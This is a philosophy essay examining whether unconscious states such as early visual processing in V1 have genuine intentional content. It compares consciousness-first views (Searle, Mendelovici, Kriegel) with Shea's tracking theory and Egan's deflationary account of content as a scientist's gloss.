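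Clark's objection is more serious because it also applies to the causal version. Searle considers people whose brains are in the state that normally goes with wanting water but who are built in a way that prevents them from becoming conscious of the desire. He says the state is blocked but still accessible in principle. Clark asks us to suppose that consciousness comes from an extra module that monitors the rest of the brain, and that humans have this module and hamsters do not. Suppose someone could install one in a hamster. If this means the hamster's states were accessible in principle all along, there is hardly any limit to unconscious content, and Clark wonders whether the right hardware might make even a cactus aware of how sunlight affects its growth. If it does not, it is hard to see why the states of a human born without the module should count as merely blocked. Searle needs a principled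 difference between removing an obstacle and adding a new ability, and describing the state as blocked does not provide one.

Two other critics, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenal intentionality, challenge the notion of aspectual shape or how widely it applies. Martin Davies, in *Consciousness and the varieties of aboutness* (1994), argues that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive scientists rely on other kinds that do not need consciousness. Van Gulick, in *Why the connection argument doesn't work* (1995), argues that Searle has implicitly built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape, and that on a less loaded notion, something other than consciousness could account for it.

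Van Gulick's complaint fits Searle's text. Searle says that an aspect must matter to the agent, and he explains this in terms of the agent's point of view. If he means a conscious point of view, early visual states lack aspectual shape, but he has then assumed most of his conclusion. If an aspect matters whenever it affects what the system does next, early visual states may well have aspectual shape. One group of neurons could respond to a cup's position and another to the same cup's colour, with different effects on behaviour. Searle can insist on the more demanding notion, but then he has to show that cognitive scientists use it. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many of them even care whether such states count as mental.

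### Experiences that nobody notices

Searle discusses people with chronic back pain who are completely unconscious in sleep but move to protect their backs. He finds it natural to say that the pain continues through the night, but he thinks this means only that the neural process that can cause a felt pain is still going on. One could instead take the description more literally and suppose that the pain itself is there while the sleeper is unaware of it.

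Bourget and Pitt take something like this second option for some of the states that scientists call unconscious. Mendelovici and Bourget compare these unnoticed experiences to a neighbour's experiences, which exist even though we are not aware of them. A brain might contain experiences that its owner knows nothing about, and these might belong to the owner or to another subject in the same head. On the phenomenal intentionality theory, a hidden experience would have intentionality in the ordinary way.

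Coleman instead thinks that a mental quality, such as the particular blueness in an experience of blue, can exist when nobody is conscious of it, so there need be no hidden experience. He borrows a comparison with old cinema film, whose colours are still there when the projector is off. People first learn about mental qualities by being conscious of them, but consciousness may be no more essential to those qualities than being drinkable is to water. Galen Strawson objects that such a quality can't exist without consciousness, just as a bend in a branch can't exist without the branch. Coleman replies that this assumes mental qualities are only ever features of consciousness, whereas many things besides branches can bend.

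He is right that this objection begs the question, but his own case for unconscious qualities does not show that V1 has any. He holds that the mental is essentially intentional, that intentionality rests on mental qualities, and that some of the mind is unconscious. If all three claims are true, there must be unconscious mental qualities somewhere, but not necessarily in the early visual system. Searle and Mendelovici would deny that its states are mental in the relevant sense.

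It is difficult to test for a hidden experience, because a person who can report an experience is already aware of it. Coleman offers some ways to identify a mental quality without relying on consciousness. Mental qualities account for how experiences resemble and differ from one another, and they have characteristic effects on what people do. If someone's unconscious colour states resembled one another in the same ways as their conscious ones, with purple between red and blue, and helped them to sort objects in the same way, that would be some evidence that the same qualities were present. But a digital camera also stores colours in an orderly way and can be used to sort objects. Treating order and effects as sufficient for a mental quality comes close to a functional role theory of intentionality, which most consciousness-first philosophers reject.

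Better evidence would have to come from a general theory of consciousness. Suppose researchers confirmed such a theory in cases where people can say what they experience. If it implied that activity in V1 is conscious by itself, that would be a good reason to believe in unnoticed experiences in V1. If it tied consciousness to later stages of vision, or to the sharing of information across the brain, that would be a good reason not to.

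Even the first result would not be enough, because if consciousness fixes content, the hidden experience must also have the right character for the content that scientists ascribe. An unnoticed experience of depth would not make a neuron's activity about disparity, and it is hard to say what an experience of disparity would be like. V1 neurons also respond as though the striped patch were at several depths at once, so there might have to be several hidden experiences that conflict with one another and with what the person sees. Mendelovici and Bourget think that unnoticed experience is plausible in a few cases, such as blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. They doubt that it explains unconscious states in general, because cognitive scientists posit too many kinds of unconscious state, with too many contents that nobody can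 introspect.

### Borrowed content

If early visual states are not conscious, they might still get their content from states that are. In *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, Kriegel (2007) suggests that all nonconscious states represent by standing in some relation to conscious representations. According to the Stanford entry, Bourget argues for a view of this kind by pointing out that the low-level systems that supposedly have unconscious intentional states do not seem intentional when they are outside the organisms they belong to.

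If surgeons removed a patch of V1 and kept it alive in a dish, with electrodes supplying exactly the signals that used to come from the eyes, its neurons would add and square their inputs as before. Most people would probably not think the tissue was about the distance of a cup, or about anything else. But if the patch had intentionality of its own, it should have kept it. So perhaps it had intentionality only because it was part of a creature with conscious experiences.

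However, surgery cuts the patch off from the conscious mind, from the cups and tables that used to affect it, and from the later stages that used its output. A tracking theorist who thinks that content depends on present causal links would therefore expect it to lose its content. A fairer test would remove only the connection to consciousness and keep the other links, perhaps by connecting the patch to two cameras and a robot arm that reaches for cups. It is much less obvious that the patch would then not be about depth. The original case may be harder for theorists who base content on evolutionary history, since an organ keeps its history after it is removed. But they could reply that people's first impressions of tissue in a dish are a poor guide to what it represents.

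Another question is which content a state borrows. When a person consciously sees a cup at a certain distance, a neuron that got its content directly from this experience should represent distance, but vision scientists say that it represents disparity. Keeping their description requires a rule for deriving contents that are never conscious from conscious ones, and a mere connection to the rest of the mind does not provide one.

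Kriegel's later account does provide a rule. A nonconscious state has a certain content if and only if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except the facts about derived content, which the account is meant to explain. The interpreter does not have to exist, so the content comes from the conscious states that a merely possible being would have. Mendelovici and Bourget expect the interpreter's verdicts to agree well with those of cognitive scientists, since both would ascribe contents for some of the same reasons. A V1 neuron could therefore be about disparity even though nobody has ever experienced a disparity. But an ideal interpreter would presumably have reasons for choosing disparity, such as what makes the neuron fire and how later stages use its output. It is unclear why the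 neuron also needs an interpreter if those facts are enough to make the ascription correct, or what the interpreter would be getting right if they are not.

### Comparing the costs

The views differ on a rejected match in V1. Searle has to say that the match is not literally false, because it never represented anything about depth. Vision researchers could accept this, since their models of the neurons would still work. Linguists would lose more, because Searle would replace their explanation with a promise that neuroscientists will find another. Everyone would also need a clearer account than Searle's of what could become conscious, in order to decide which states to stop treating as representations.

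On the hidden-experience view, the match can be literally false and scientists can go on talking as they do, but they would have to accept many experiences that nobody has reported, with contents nobody can imagine experiencing. Coleman posits unfelt qualities instead, which may be less strange, but he would still have to find them in V1. Positing such experiences or qualities is reasonable for a few borderline cases, but doing so for the whole of early vision requires much larger assumptions.

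The borrowed-content views need no hidden experience and also allow the match to be false. They make the match's content depend on something outside it, as tracking theorists do when they appeal to a state's environment or history. Unlike environment or history, though, the outside factor in the borrowed-content views doesn't help explain the processing. Later processing suppresses the false match in the same way whatever the person is conscious of and whatever an imaginary interpreter would think. For early vision, where borrowed content would add nothing to the explanation, the two-kinds view seems the simpler choice for someone already convinced that aboutness comes from consciousness.

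## The view that tracking content is genuine intentionality

Tracking theorists can agree that a match in V1 presents nothing to anyone. But an animal relies on such matches when it reaches for things, and if it relied on a false one, it might grasp where there is nothing. They hold that a state that guides an animal in this way is about the world, as fully as seeing a cup is.

Dretske and Millikan developed early versions of this view, in which states get their content from learning or natural selection. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) gives a more recent and very detailed version. Nicholas Shea starts with states like those in early vision and puts aside any whose content might depend on consciousness, as well as beliefs, which people justify and offer to one another as reasons. He gives little weight to intuitions about what a neuron represents, because it is unclear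 why they should be reliable. Instead, he requires a theory of content to show why scientists can explain behaviour better by mentioning content.

### What counts as success

Shea thinks scientists posit representations mainly to explain how a system manages to do something, so he first defines the tasks a system can succeed or fail at. He calls these task functions, and they have two parts.

The outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. A squirrel that gets nuts from a bird feeder despite the wind, a thin branch and a "squirrel-proof" collar achieves a robust outcome. A ball that constantly shakes itself, and so ends up at the bottom of a crater, does not, because its shaking does not depend on any input.

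The outcome must also be stabilised, which means producing it in the past helps to explain why the system is disposed to produce it now. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback. An outcome can also help keep an individual organism alive, which preserves its habits. All three processes are at work when a mountain chickadee flies back to food it has hidden. Finding hidden food helped its ancestors to reproduce, has rewarded this bird before, and is part of the reason it has not starved.

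History matters because without it nothing would count as failure. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles, by chance, a robot that always travels to one spot on the workbench. If a knock then made it go somewhere else, we would have no reason to call this a mistake. But if there is a power source at the original spot and the robot has recharged there several times, its recharging helps to explain why it is still running. A knock that sends it elsewhere now makes it fail. Shea accepts that an exact copy of a monkey, created by lightning in a swamp, would at first have no contents of the kind he describes. But it would begin to acquire them as soon as it learned from what it did or kept itself alive, whereas on standard evolutionary theories it would have none even after a long life.

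Shea also counts as functions the outcomes that someone has designed a system to produce. These functions come from the designer's intentions, much as the drinks machine's errors depend on what its owners want. But the chickadee can succeed or fail at finding its food whether or not anyone wants it to. Shea looks to cases like this for original content.

### Which relation fixes the content

A system can achieve its task functions by using internal states that stand in useful relations to its surroundings. Shea considers two such relations. The simpler is correlation. A state F carries correlational information about a condition G if

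P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

that is, if the probability of G when F occurs differs from the probability of G overall. For the correlation to be exploitable, F has to raise the probability of G throughout some region, or lower it throughout that region, for a single underlying reason. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and the same shade on leaves happens to be a sign of a plant toxin. Someone who has been ill after eating green meat and therefore avoids green leaves is right to do so, but only by luck, because the two correlations have nothing to do with each other.

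The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, where individual cells fire when the rat is in particular places. If relations among the cells correspond to spatial relations among the places, the rat can use the cells as a map to work out a route to food.

Every internal state correlates with many things, so correlation alone cannot determine a state's content. Shea therefore proposes that a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system achieves its task functions by processing such states. The role is unmediated if the explanation does not also need to cite a correlation between that condition and some further condition. He makes a parallel proposal for structural correspondence.

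### A robot that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the theory with an imaginary robot that moves back and forth along a line. One internal register, r, varies with the robot's position. Another register, t, takes random values until the robot happens to stop at a power source and recharge, which fixes t at its current value. The robot subtracts one register from the other,

δ = t − r

and a further component, a, turns the result into a speed and direction for the wheels.

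Suppose the power source is 70 centimetres along the line and t is now 70. If the robot is at 30, δ is 40 and the robot moves forwards, slowing as δ shrinks and stopping when δ reaches zero. If the robot starts at 90, δ is −20 and it moves back. The robot therefore reaches the power source from many starting points, and it does so because of what happened when it recharged. Reaching the power source is one of its task functions.

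The correlations that explain this success give the registers their contents. Register r represents the robot's position, t the location of the power source, and δ the distance between them. On the output side, a represents the velocity at which the robot is to move.

If a lamp stands at one end of the bench, r will also correlate with the brightness of the light where the robot is. But brightness helps to explain how the robot reaches the power source only because it correlates with position, so r does not represent brightness. Shea's rough test for such cases is to ask which correlation would most improve the robot's performance if it were stronger, and most harm it if it were weaker. Making r a more reliable guide to position would help the robot more than making it a more reliable guide to brightness.

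The theory leaves some contents indeterminate. In the robot's small world, the only place worth reaching is the power source, so t could equally represent "power source here" or "somewhere worth reaching here". Shea thinks this is the right result for such a simple system. Many phenomenal intentionality theorists would see this indeterminacy as a sign that t has no real content, since they think conscious thoughts are more determinate.

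Shea applies the same reasoning to an experiment in which monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue told them whether to respond to colour or direction of movement to earn juice on that trial, and they answered by moving their eyes. Cells in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both colour and movement on every trial, but only the relevant information affected the monkey's choice. The activity of these cells also correlates with activity in the monkey's sensory areas, but that correlation would help to explain how the monkey gets juice only if we add that sensory activity correlates with the dots. On Shea's theory, the cells therefore represent the colour and movement of the dots rather than the sensory activity.

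Content assigned this way may not always match what scientists say a neuron represents. A V1 neuron's correlation with disparity presumably helps an animal grasp a branch only because disparity correlates with depth. By Shea's standard, the neuron might therefore represent how far the branch is from the point on which the eyes converge, rather than the angle between its positions in the two images. Shea expects some revisions of this kind. If the neuron does represent depth, a rejected match would be literally false, since there is no surface at the depth it indicates.

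### How accuracy explains success

Suppose a fault makes r read 10 centimetres too high. The robot stops at 60, where r is 70, and its battery runs down. It fails because r misrepresents its position. When r, t and δ are accurate and the wheels work, it succeeds. Shea regards this pattern, in which accuracy explains success and inaccuracy explains failure, as central to how cognitive scientists use representations. For instance, a rat that misrepresents its place in a maze sets off in the wrong direction and does not reach the food.

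A sceptic might reply that the word "accurate" is unnecessary. One could describe how the robot's surroundings affect r, how r affects δ, how δ affects the wheels, and how the wheels move the robot. Shea agrees that such a causal story is always available in principle. But it makes each journey look like a separate process, with its own inputs and movements, and obscures the fact that all the journeys end at the same place because the robot's states correspond to where things are.

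Shea contrasts this with a rifle, an example he takes from the philosopher William Ramsey. Pulling the trigger moves the firing pin, which fires the bullet. Saying that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger adds nothing, because each step of the representational explanation matches a step of the causal one. The rifle cannot reach the same distant result from different starting points. So Shea does not attribute content to every state that reliably responds to something.

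Content also helps to predict how errors spread. Suppose a visual system works out how an object is moving by first representing the colour and movement of small patches of its surface. A mistake about the colour of a patch may lead to a mistake about the movement of the whole object. If the processing runs in only one direction, a mistake about the whole object will not cause one about the patch. These predictions depend on real states inside the system that carry the contents, and would be hard to make if contents merely summarised the system's behaviour.

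Naturalists think this is enough for aboutness. The states are about things outside the system, they can misrepresent those things, and no one has to interpret them. Foraging honeybees do not need to understand another bee's dance to fly to the nectar it indicates; they only have to be disposed to fly in the right direction. Shea thinks brain states can likewise have content without anything in the brain reading them. *Problems of representation I* (Ryder 2009) describes a minimal notion on which anything with semantic properties, such as truth conditions or reference, is a representation. If Shea is right, the states he describes literally meet that standard, and their semantic properties do not come from anyone's mind.

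But a defender of the two-kinds view, such as Mendelovici, could accept almost all of this. Mendelovici could call Shea's theory an excellent account of tracking representation and add that its explanation of success shows only that such representation is real and useful. To show that tracking content is genuine intentionality, a naturalist has to argue that it is the same thing, or the same kind of thing, that people notice when they notice that a thought is about Paris.

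Shea's theory supports the claim that unconscious states have content of their own, but it does not establish that there is only one kind of aboutness, and Shea does not argue that there is. He thinks that conscious states and beliefs will need a different theory, perhaps more than one. His book opens with a remark by Martin Davies that correlation and function might explain the aboutness of states below the level of belief but would probably not explain the content of beliefs. Shea is also optimistic about explaining the lower-level states, and he hopes that doing so will be a useful step towards explaining the others.

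### Have naturalists explained intentionality?

Piccinini makes the stronger claim in answer to Mendelovici and Bourget's 2023 charge that naturalists have made little progress. Mendelovici and Bourget require naturalists to show that their proposed basis is sufficient for intentionality and that their theory makes correct predictions about the cases it is meant to cover. They also distinguish several "easy" problems of aboutness, such as explaining the representations that brain scientists posit, from the "hard" problem of explaining the feature that people notice in their own thoughts and experiences.

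Piccinini responds that consciousness cannot explain intentionality in general, because much intentionality is unconscious. He would begin with the unconscious cases and bring in consciousness when needed. He does not think sufficiency is a separate problem, since whatever explains intentionality must be sufficient for it.

Piccinini also gives examples of progress, including an account of how people can deliberately think of things that do not exist. He suggests that the brain can recombine its representations and keep track of how far the result departs from its background model of the world. Someone could imagine a unicorn, for example, by combining representations of a horse and a horn, without mistaking the result for part of their surroundings. This is an advance on theories that can treat thoughts of non-existent things only as errors.

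In the discussion that followed, Mendelovici agreed that whatever explains intentionality is sufficient for it, but pointed out that this does not show that any particular theory has explained it. She is right, because a theory could account for error and for thoughts about unicorns and still leave out the feature she and Bourget have in mind. They argue that even the capacity to misrepresent can occur without intentionality, so finding that capacity in an unconscious state does not prove that the state has what conscious thoughts have. Mendelovici and Bourget can answer the appeal to correct predictions by pointing to the mismatch over colour.

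Piccinini also makes the fair objection that it would be wrong to reduce the problem to the intentional side of conscious experience and then dismiss progress on everything else. Conscious states also play functional roles, and any full account of these states will include a theory of those roles. He and Mendelovici ended the exchange closer than their opening statements suggest. Mendelovici proposed that everyone might agree that there is something like representation in unconscious states and something like representation in conscious ones, and that identifying the two is a substantive claim. Piccinini replied that he needed to learn more about what she thinks conscious states have beyond being conscious.

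His earlier work gives naturalists another reason for caution. In *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, Morgan and Piccinini (2017) argue that the brain contains representations in a clear sense, but they accept that mindless systems such as plants do too. They do not think that attributing content to neural states in general is enough to explain the intentionality of minds. They conclude that scientists still have to identify a distinctively mental kind of representation that would explain the puzzling features of beliefs and desires, and they expect to find it in particular neural mechanisms, not in consciousness.

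### Papineau on the brain in a vat

Papineau comes closest to saying there is only one kind of aboutness, because he applies a naturalist theory to conscious experience. In his book on sensory experience, he argues that experiences are intrinsic states of people and represent things in the world only because they happen to correlate with those things. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, agrees with much of this but thinks that correlation cannot capture the mistake made by the brain in a vat in her example, which is mistaken because the world does not match how things seem to it.

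Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken but cannot find a good way to understand "conform". It might mean that an accurate experience resembles the world. He doubts that Mendelovici would accept this, because she sharply distinguishes the world as people experience it from the world beyond. Alternatively, an experience of a yellow ball might be accurate when something has the power that typically causes such experiences. But the computer that feeds the brain its signals has this power, so on this reading the brain would be right.

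Papineau thinks Mendelovici has confused two properties of an experience. One belongs to the vehicle and includes its felt character and internal structure. The other is the property of representing something, such as that a yellow ball is there. He holds that the vehicle, however rich it feels, is "representationally dumb" on its own and gets its content from its connections with the environment. He doesn't mind others calling the structure of experience "intentionality", but he sees nothing in that structure that represents anything beyond it. He concludes that naturalist representation is the only kind.

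He adds that naturalists can account for the intuition that the brain is mistaken in various ways. A theory on which content depends on history could explain it in some cases. If surgeons moved someone's brain into the vat last night, the states it formed through years of dealing with real balls could still be about balls, and its experience this morning would be wrong. The intuition would be harder to explain this way for a brain that had always been in the vat, which would have dealt only with the computer.

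Papineau's reply works well against the brain-in-a-vat argument, because Mendelovici needs an account of what the brain gets wrong, but it does not prove that no such account is possible. As a naturalist, Papineau also disagrees with her on an unexpected point. She thinks that tracking cannot make anything present to a person, whereas he thinks that what is present to a person is not yet about anything.

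### Content for the subject

Consciousness-first philosophers often say that genuine content must be content *for* the subject. Kriegel's distinction between representing something and representing it to someone is one version. This demand can mean several things. If it is a neutral requirement, any theory of aboutness should meet it, and most unconscious states probably fail it.

It might mean that the content must matter to the whole animal. Shea's theory can satisfy this version, because a task function is something the whole system achieves. A monkey that misrepresents the colour of the dots, for example, gets no juice. This requirement allows early visual states but excludes tree rings, because whether the rings are right or wrong about the tree's age makes no difference to whether the tree succeeds at anything.

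It might instead mean that the person can use the content in reasoning and speech. That would exclude disparity and the rejected matches. But this availability is functional, and to say that it requires felt experience is a further claim. A naturalist could accept the requirement for beliefs but deny that it applies to every state with content. In general, a person can get something right or wrong without being able to report it.

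Kriegel uses "for the subject" in a stronger sense, meaning that the content is present to the person in experience. If the phrase means this, the requirement is not neutral, because a state can meet it only by being conscious or by being suitably linked to a conscious state, and naturalists deny that content needs either. Mendelovici's charge that causal relations cannot produce content will likewise persuade only those who already think the states Shea describes are missing something.

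A consciousness-first philosopher can answer that presence is what people find when they examine their own thoughts and experiences. Even if so, it does not follow that presence is essential to aboutness. People who had only seen liquid water might think that water had to flow, and they would be wrong about ice. The samples that fix Mendelovici's definition are all conscious, so they cannot by themselves show whether aboutness can also occur without consciousness.

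The demand is fairer when it concerns conscious experience, which Papineau addresses and Shea leaves aside. Anyone who says that naturalist representation is the only kind must explain why a blue cup seems to be present to the person who sees it. Papineau can say that the felt character of the experience belongs to the vehicle and that its connection with cups comes from elsewhere. But the experience does not seem to divide this way. People who look at a cup seem to be aware of the cup itself rather than a feeling that happens to go with cups.

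## The view that content is a description useful to scientists

Shea thinks there is a fact about what a neuron in V1 represents, and that vision scientists could be wrong about it. Frances Egan accepts that the neuron responds to some things and not to others, but she doubts that such facts ever single out one content. She thinks scientists pick the content themselves, by choosing the description that suits what they want to explain. Her argument does not depend on any view about consciousness.

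### The function and the gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), starts with a machine that adds. We can pair each of its physical states with a number. The machine adds if going into the state for 2 and then the state for 3 causes it to go into the state for 5, and likewise for other numbers. When we call it an adder, we are already treating its states as standing for numbers. Egan calls these numbers the states' mathematical content.

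Her main example from vision is a filter in Marr's theory. It takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, blurs the image to remove noise, and works out where the intensity changes sharply. The function it computes is

∇²(G ∗ I)

where I is the image, G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) blur that averages each point with its neighbours, and ∇², the Laplacian, measures how quickly the slope of the intensity is changing.

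Suppose the intensities along one row of the image are 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. Leaving out the blur, we can approximate the Laplacian at each point by adding its two neighbours and subtracting twice its own value. For the six inner points this gives 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. The sign changes between the points with intensities 20 and 40, which is where the intensity rises most steeply. Marr and his colleague Ellen Hildreth used these changes of sign, or "zero-crossings", to find edges.

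The numbers in the calculation could be sound levels, since nothing in it is specific to light. Egan says the filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, in a brain in a vat, or on a planet where light behaved differently. She makes the same point about Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's model of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knew the positions of the ship and some buried treasure relative to home port could set a course by the same subtraction.

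Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that Egan compares computational models to measurement. We can use numbers for temperatures because the two have a similar structure, but a cup of tea at 60°C has no special relationship with the number 60. Similarly, Egan does not mean that the visual system thinks about numbers. Orlandi wonders whether "content" is the right word for what is only a mapping, and it does seem a weak sort of content.

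The function alone does not explain how people see. We also need to know that, in our surroundings, sharp changes in intensity that show up under several amounts of blur usually come from physical boundaries, such as the edge of a table. Egan calls general facts like this the ecological component of a theory. These facts, the function, the algorithm and the neural hardware make up what she calls the theory proper, which she thinks fully explains why the filter helps people see.

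Vision scientists also say that the filter's output represents edges. Egan classes "edge" as cognitive content and places it in an intentional gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory. People want to know how they see objects, and talk of edges connects that question to a theory about Laplacians, whose relevance is not obvious. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan adds that a gloss helps researchers follow processing from one stage to the next and, early in a project, can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

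### What changes when the gloss changes

Egan imagines a mechanism called Visua, which computes depth from disparity. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate of Visua has states that vary with shadows instead of the edges of objects. Tracking shadows helps the creatures there see what is around them. A publisher asks for a single textbook to sell on both planets, so its author invents the word "edgedow", which covers both edges and shadows.

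| | Earth | Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Function, algorithm and hardware | The same | The same |
| What the states vary with | Edges | Shadows |
| Content in the local textbook | Edge | Shadow |
| Content in the shared textbook | Edgedow | Edgedow |

The shared textbook sells badly on Earth because readers need an appendix to translate its claims about "edgedows" into claims about edges, which are what they wanted to know about.

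A tracking theorist can accept the two local textbooks, since they would expect content to differ when the surroundings do. The choice between "edge" and "edgedow" on Earth is more of a problem, because the mechanism and its surroundings are the same whichever word the author uses, and the states vary with both edges and edgedows. Egan thinks the only reason to prefer "edge" is that it suits readers' interests. She has argued similarly against Shea that there are many objective correlations to choose from and that his way of choosing depends on the explainer's interests. Shea replies that he relies only on causal explanation, which every science uses, so representation is no more relative to interests than the properties that other sciences describe.

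Egan's argument also applies to real animals. A frog flicks out its tongue when a certain state occurs in its visual system, and that state correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. Egan says that a scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment will probably choose "fly" as the content, while one who studies how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is wrong if its content is "fly" but right if its content is "small dark moving thing".

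A similar account applies to a rejected match in V1. The neuron has added and squared its inputs correctly, so on Egan's view the match is false only relative to the task of seeing depth, which vision scientists set out to explain.

Orlandi is not persuaded by such cases. Scientists may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it does not follow that the neurons represent nothing, or that their content depends on what scientists want to know. This seems right, since mountains have no exact boundaries and yet do not depend on the interests of mapmakers. A tracking theorist could say that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate between "fly" and "frog food", much as Shea does for his robot. But if "small dark moving thing" is also among the candidates, there may be no fact about whether the frog made a mistake with the pellet.

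Egan also argues that content is not essential to these states, since the same filter could have been used in hearing. Orlandi answers that the filter may still have real content in the visual system, and that it is an open question whether a filter used in hearing would be in the same kind of state. Similarly, an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where someone puts it.

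Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the view from computational theories to beliefs and perception. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* reduces the view to three claims. First, treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, the same state could have had a different content, or none. Third, people always ascribe content for practical reasons, using it to describe features of the mind that are not themselves intentional. These ascriptions are still constrained, since nobody could justifiably say that a state represents share prices unless it varied with the market.

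### Fictionalism

Chomsky goes further than Egan. He thinks talk of what a visual state represents belongs to the informal presentation of a theory and has no place in the science. Egan agrees that such talk is informal but thinks Chomsky underrates it, because without it nobody could see that a theory about Laplacians was a theory of vision.

Fictionalists also want to keep such talk, but they treat it as a kind of pretence. Drayson (2021) explains in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* that, for fictionalists about a subject, people can talk as if they were stating facts without being committed to the existence of the things they mention. A fictionalist about neural representation thinks that scientists may speak as if a neuron represented an edge, even though it represents nothing.

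Pretence can still be a way of keeping track of real events. When children pretend that the floor is lava, they can be right or wrong about who has fallen in, because that depends on who has touched the floor. Similarly, scientists who pretend that neurons send each other messages could make real discoveries about which neurons affect which.

Egan says that her view differs from fictionalism because fictional things cannot cause anything, whereas the states that scientists call representations cause other states and eventually behaviour. She thinks we should believe in these states, the vehicles of content, as we believe in genes. But a fictionalist can also believe in the vehicles and treat only their content as a fiction. The comparison with measurement shows a clearer difference. Someone who says that the tea is at 60°C is using a number to describe a real property of the tea, without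 pretending that the tea contains a number. Likewise, on Egan's view, a scientist who says that a state represents an edge is describing something real in convenient terms.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, states the usual realist rule that we should believe in representations if and only if our best-supported theories use them to explain things. Egan applies this rule to vehicles but exempts content by placing it outside the theory. A fictionalist has to explain why the rule does not apply to talk that scientists find useful. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, grants that fictionalism is attractive because it would keep useful talk of representations without having to explain where content comes from. But he objects that fictional representations cannot provide the explanations cognitive science requires, and that fictionalism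 still faces the problem of where content comes from.

### Is a gloss enough to explain success?

The objection about explanation also applies to Egan. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, points out that scientists typically explain why someone correctly identifies the edges in a scene by assuming that activity in their V1 represents edges in the world. If this content is only a convenient description, it is hard to see how it could explain anything.

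Egan replies that the theory proper already explains the person's success. The filter computes a certain function, its output usually correlates with physical boundaries, and later processes use that output to guide behaviour. Adding that the output represents boundaries does not explain the success any further. This is a good reply, and it puts her closer to Shea than their disagreement suggests. Both explain success by correlations that a system uses. Shea thinks these correlations also give the system's states their content when they play the right part in the explanation, a further step that Egan considers unnecessary. Anyone who finds her explanation incomplete has to say what content adds to correlation and use.

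Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, tries to show that content is not merely a commentator's addition. A lighting effect can make the visual system compute the same result, C, that it computes for a real sphere. In either case, people cup their hands to pick the thing up and expect it to roll down a slope. Matthen thinks they do so because they take it to be a sphere. If children in very different environments all came to respond like this, even with little experience of spheres, that would suggest that the link between C and spheres was built into them.

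Egan can explain the cupped hand without content. C causes the hand to cup, and cupping works because C usually occurs when a sphere is present. The expectation is harder for her to explain, since expecting something to roll already seems to be about something. But that expectation belongs to the person, and it may not tell us much about the earlier stages of vision. Replying to Matthen in *Explaining Representation*, Egan denies that unconscious states must have content of their own for the conscious experience they produce to have content.

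Another objection, from Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, is that in practice researchers cannot find the vehicles without first ascribing content. Researchers look for neural signals that correlate with something, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally take the signals to represent it. They then revise this hypothesis, perhaps deciding that the timing of the spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies think it is artificial to exclude content from the theory when researchers rely on it so heavily to identify the vehicles the theory includes.

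In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to look for a stimulus or a piece of behaviour that correlates with the signal, but finding a correlation does not yet amount to ascribing a content. She had already made a similar point about the "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus, where she thought the real achievement was to discover which locations make each cell fire and how the firing affects where the rat goes. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe all this in purely causal terms. If so, their objection shows that content is important in research, but not that the finished explanation needs it.

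Bayesian models of perception are a harder case for this view. They treat perception as estimating what is in the environment from uncertain evidence. Michael Rescorla argues that these models identify perceptual states by what they represent, such as a certain shape, so removing the content would leave little of the explanation. Egan answers that the models do not yet specify any internal structures that could carry content, and that without such vehicles there are no representations to argue about. She may be right, but her account of these models then depends on theories that nobody has written.

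*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* criticizes the view from the other direction, arguing that if content does as little as deflationists say, there is little reason to posit mental representations, and we should conclude that some cognition has no content. For unconscious states, Egan's disagreement with this conclusion is mostly about whether to keep the word "content", because she too thinks that the theory proper can do without cognitive content.

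### Who supplies the gloss?

Only someone who already has thoughts and purposes can write a gloss. A scientist who labels the frog's state "fly" understands the word and wants to explain something. Egan's account may therefore seem to assume what a theory of content should explain.

In 2014 she could accept this without much difficulty, because her subject was computational theories, which she thought should help to explain people's own intentionality. She argued that such theories would make no progress by positing more of the same mysterious thing inside the head. On this version of the view, the frog's neurons have content only relative to a scientist's description, and how the scientist's thoughts get their content is a separate question.

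A reader of the precis objected that researchers always begin with an ability they have described in intentional terms, such as knowing where an object is. Egan agreed, but rightly replied that the explanation need not be in intentional terms just because its target is. Chemists can explain why water is wet without supposing that its molecules are wet. Such explanations may still have limits. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, shares Egan's suspicion of attempts to naturalise intentionality, but quotes Sellars's warning that it is a radical mistake to think facts about knowledge reduce entirely to facts of other kinds.

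The book makes the problem worse, because it applies the same treatment to beliefs. On its account, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in them, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature. The scientist's belief about the frog would then have content only relative to another gloss, which someone would also have to supply.

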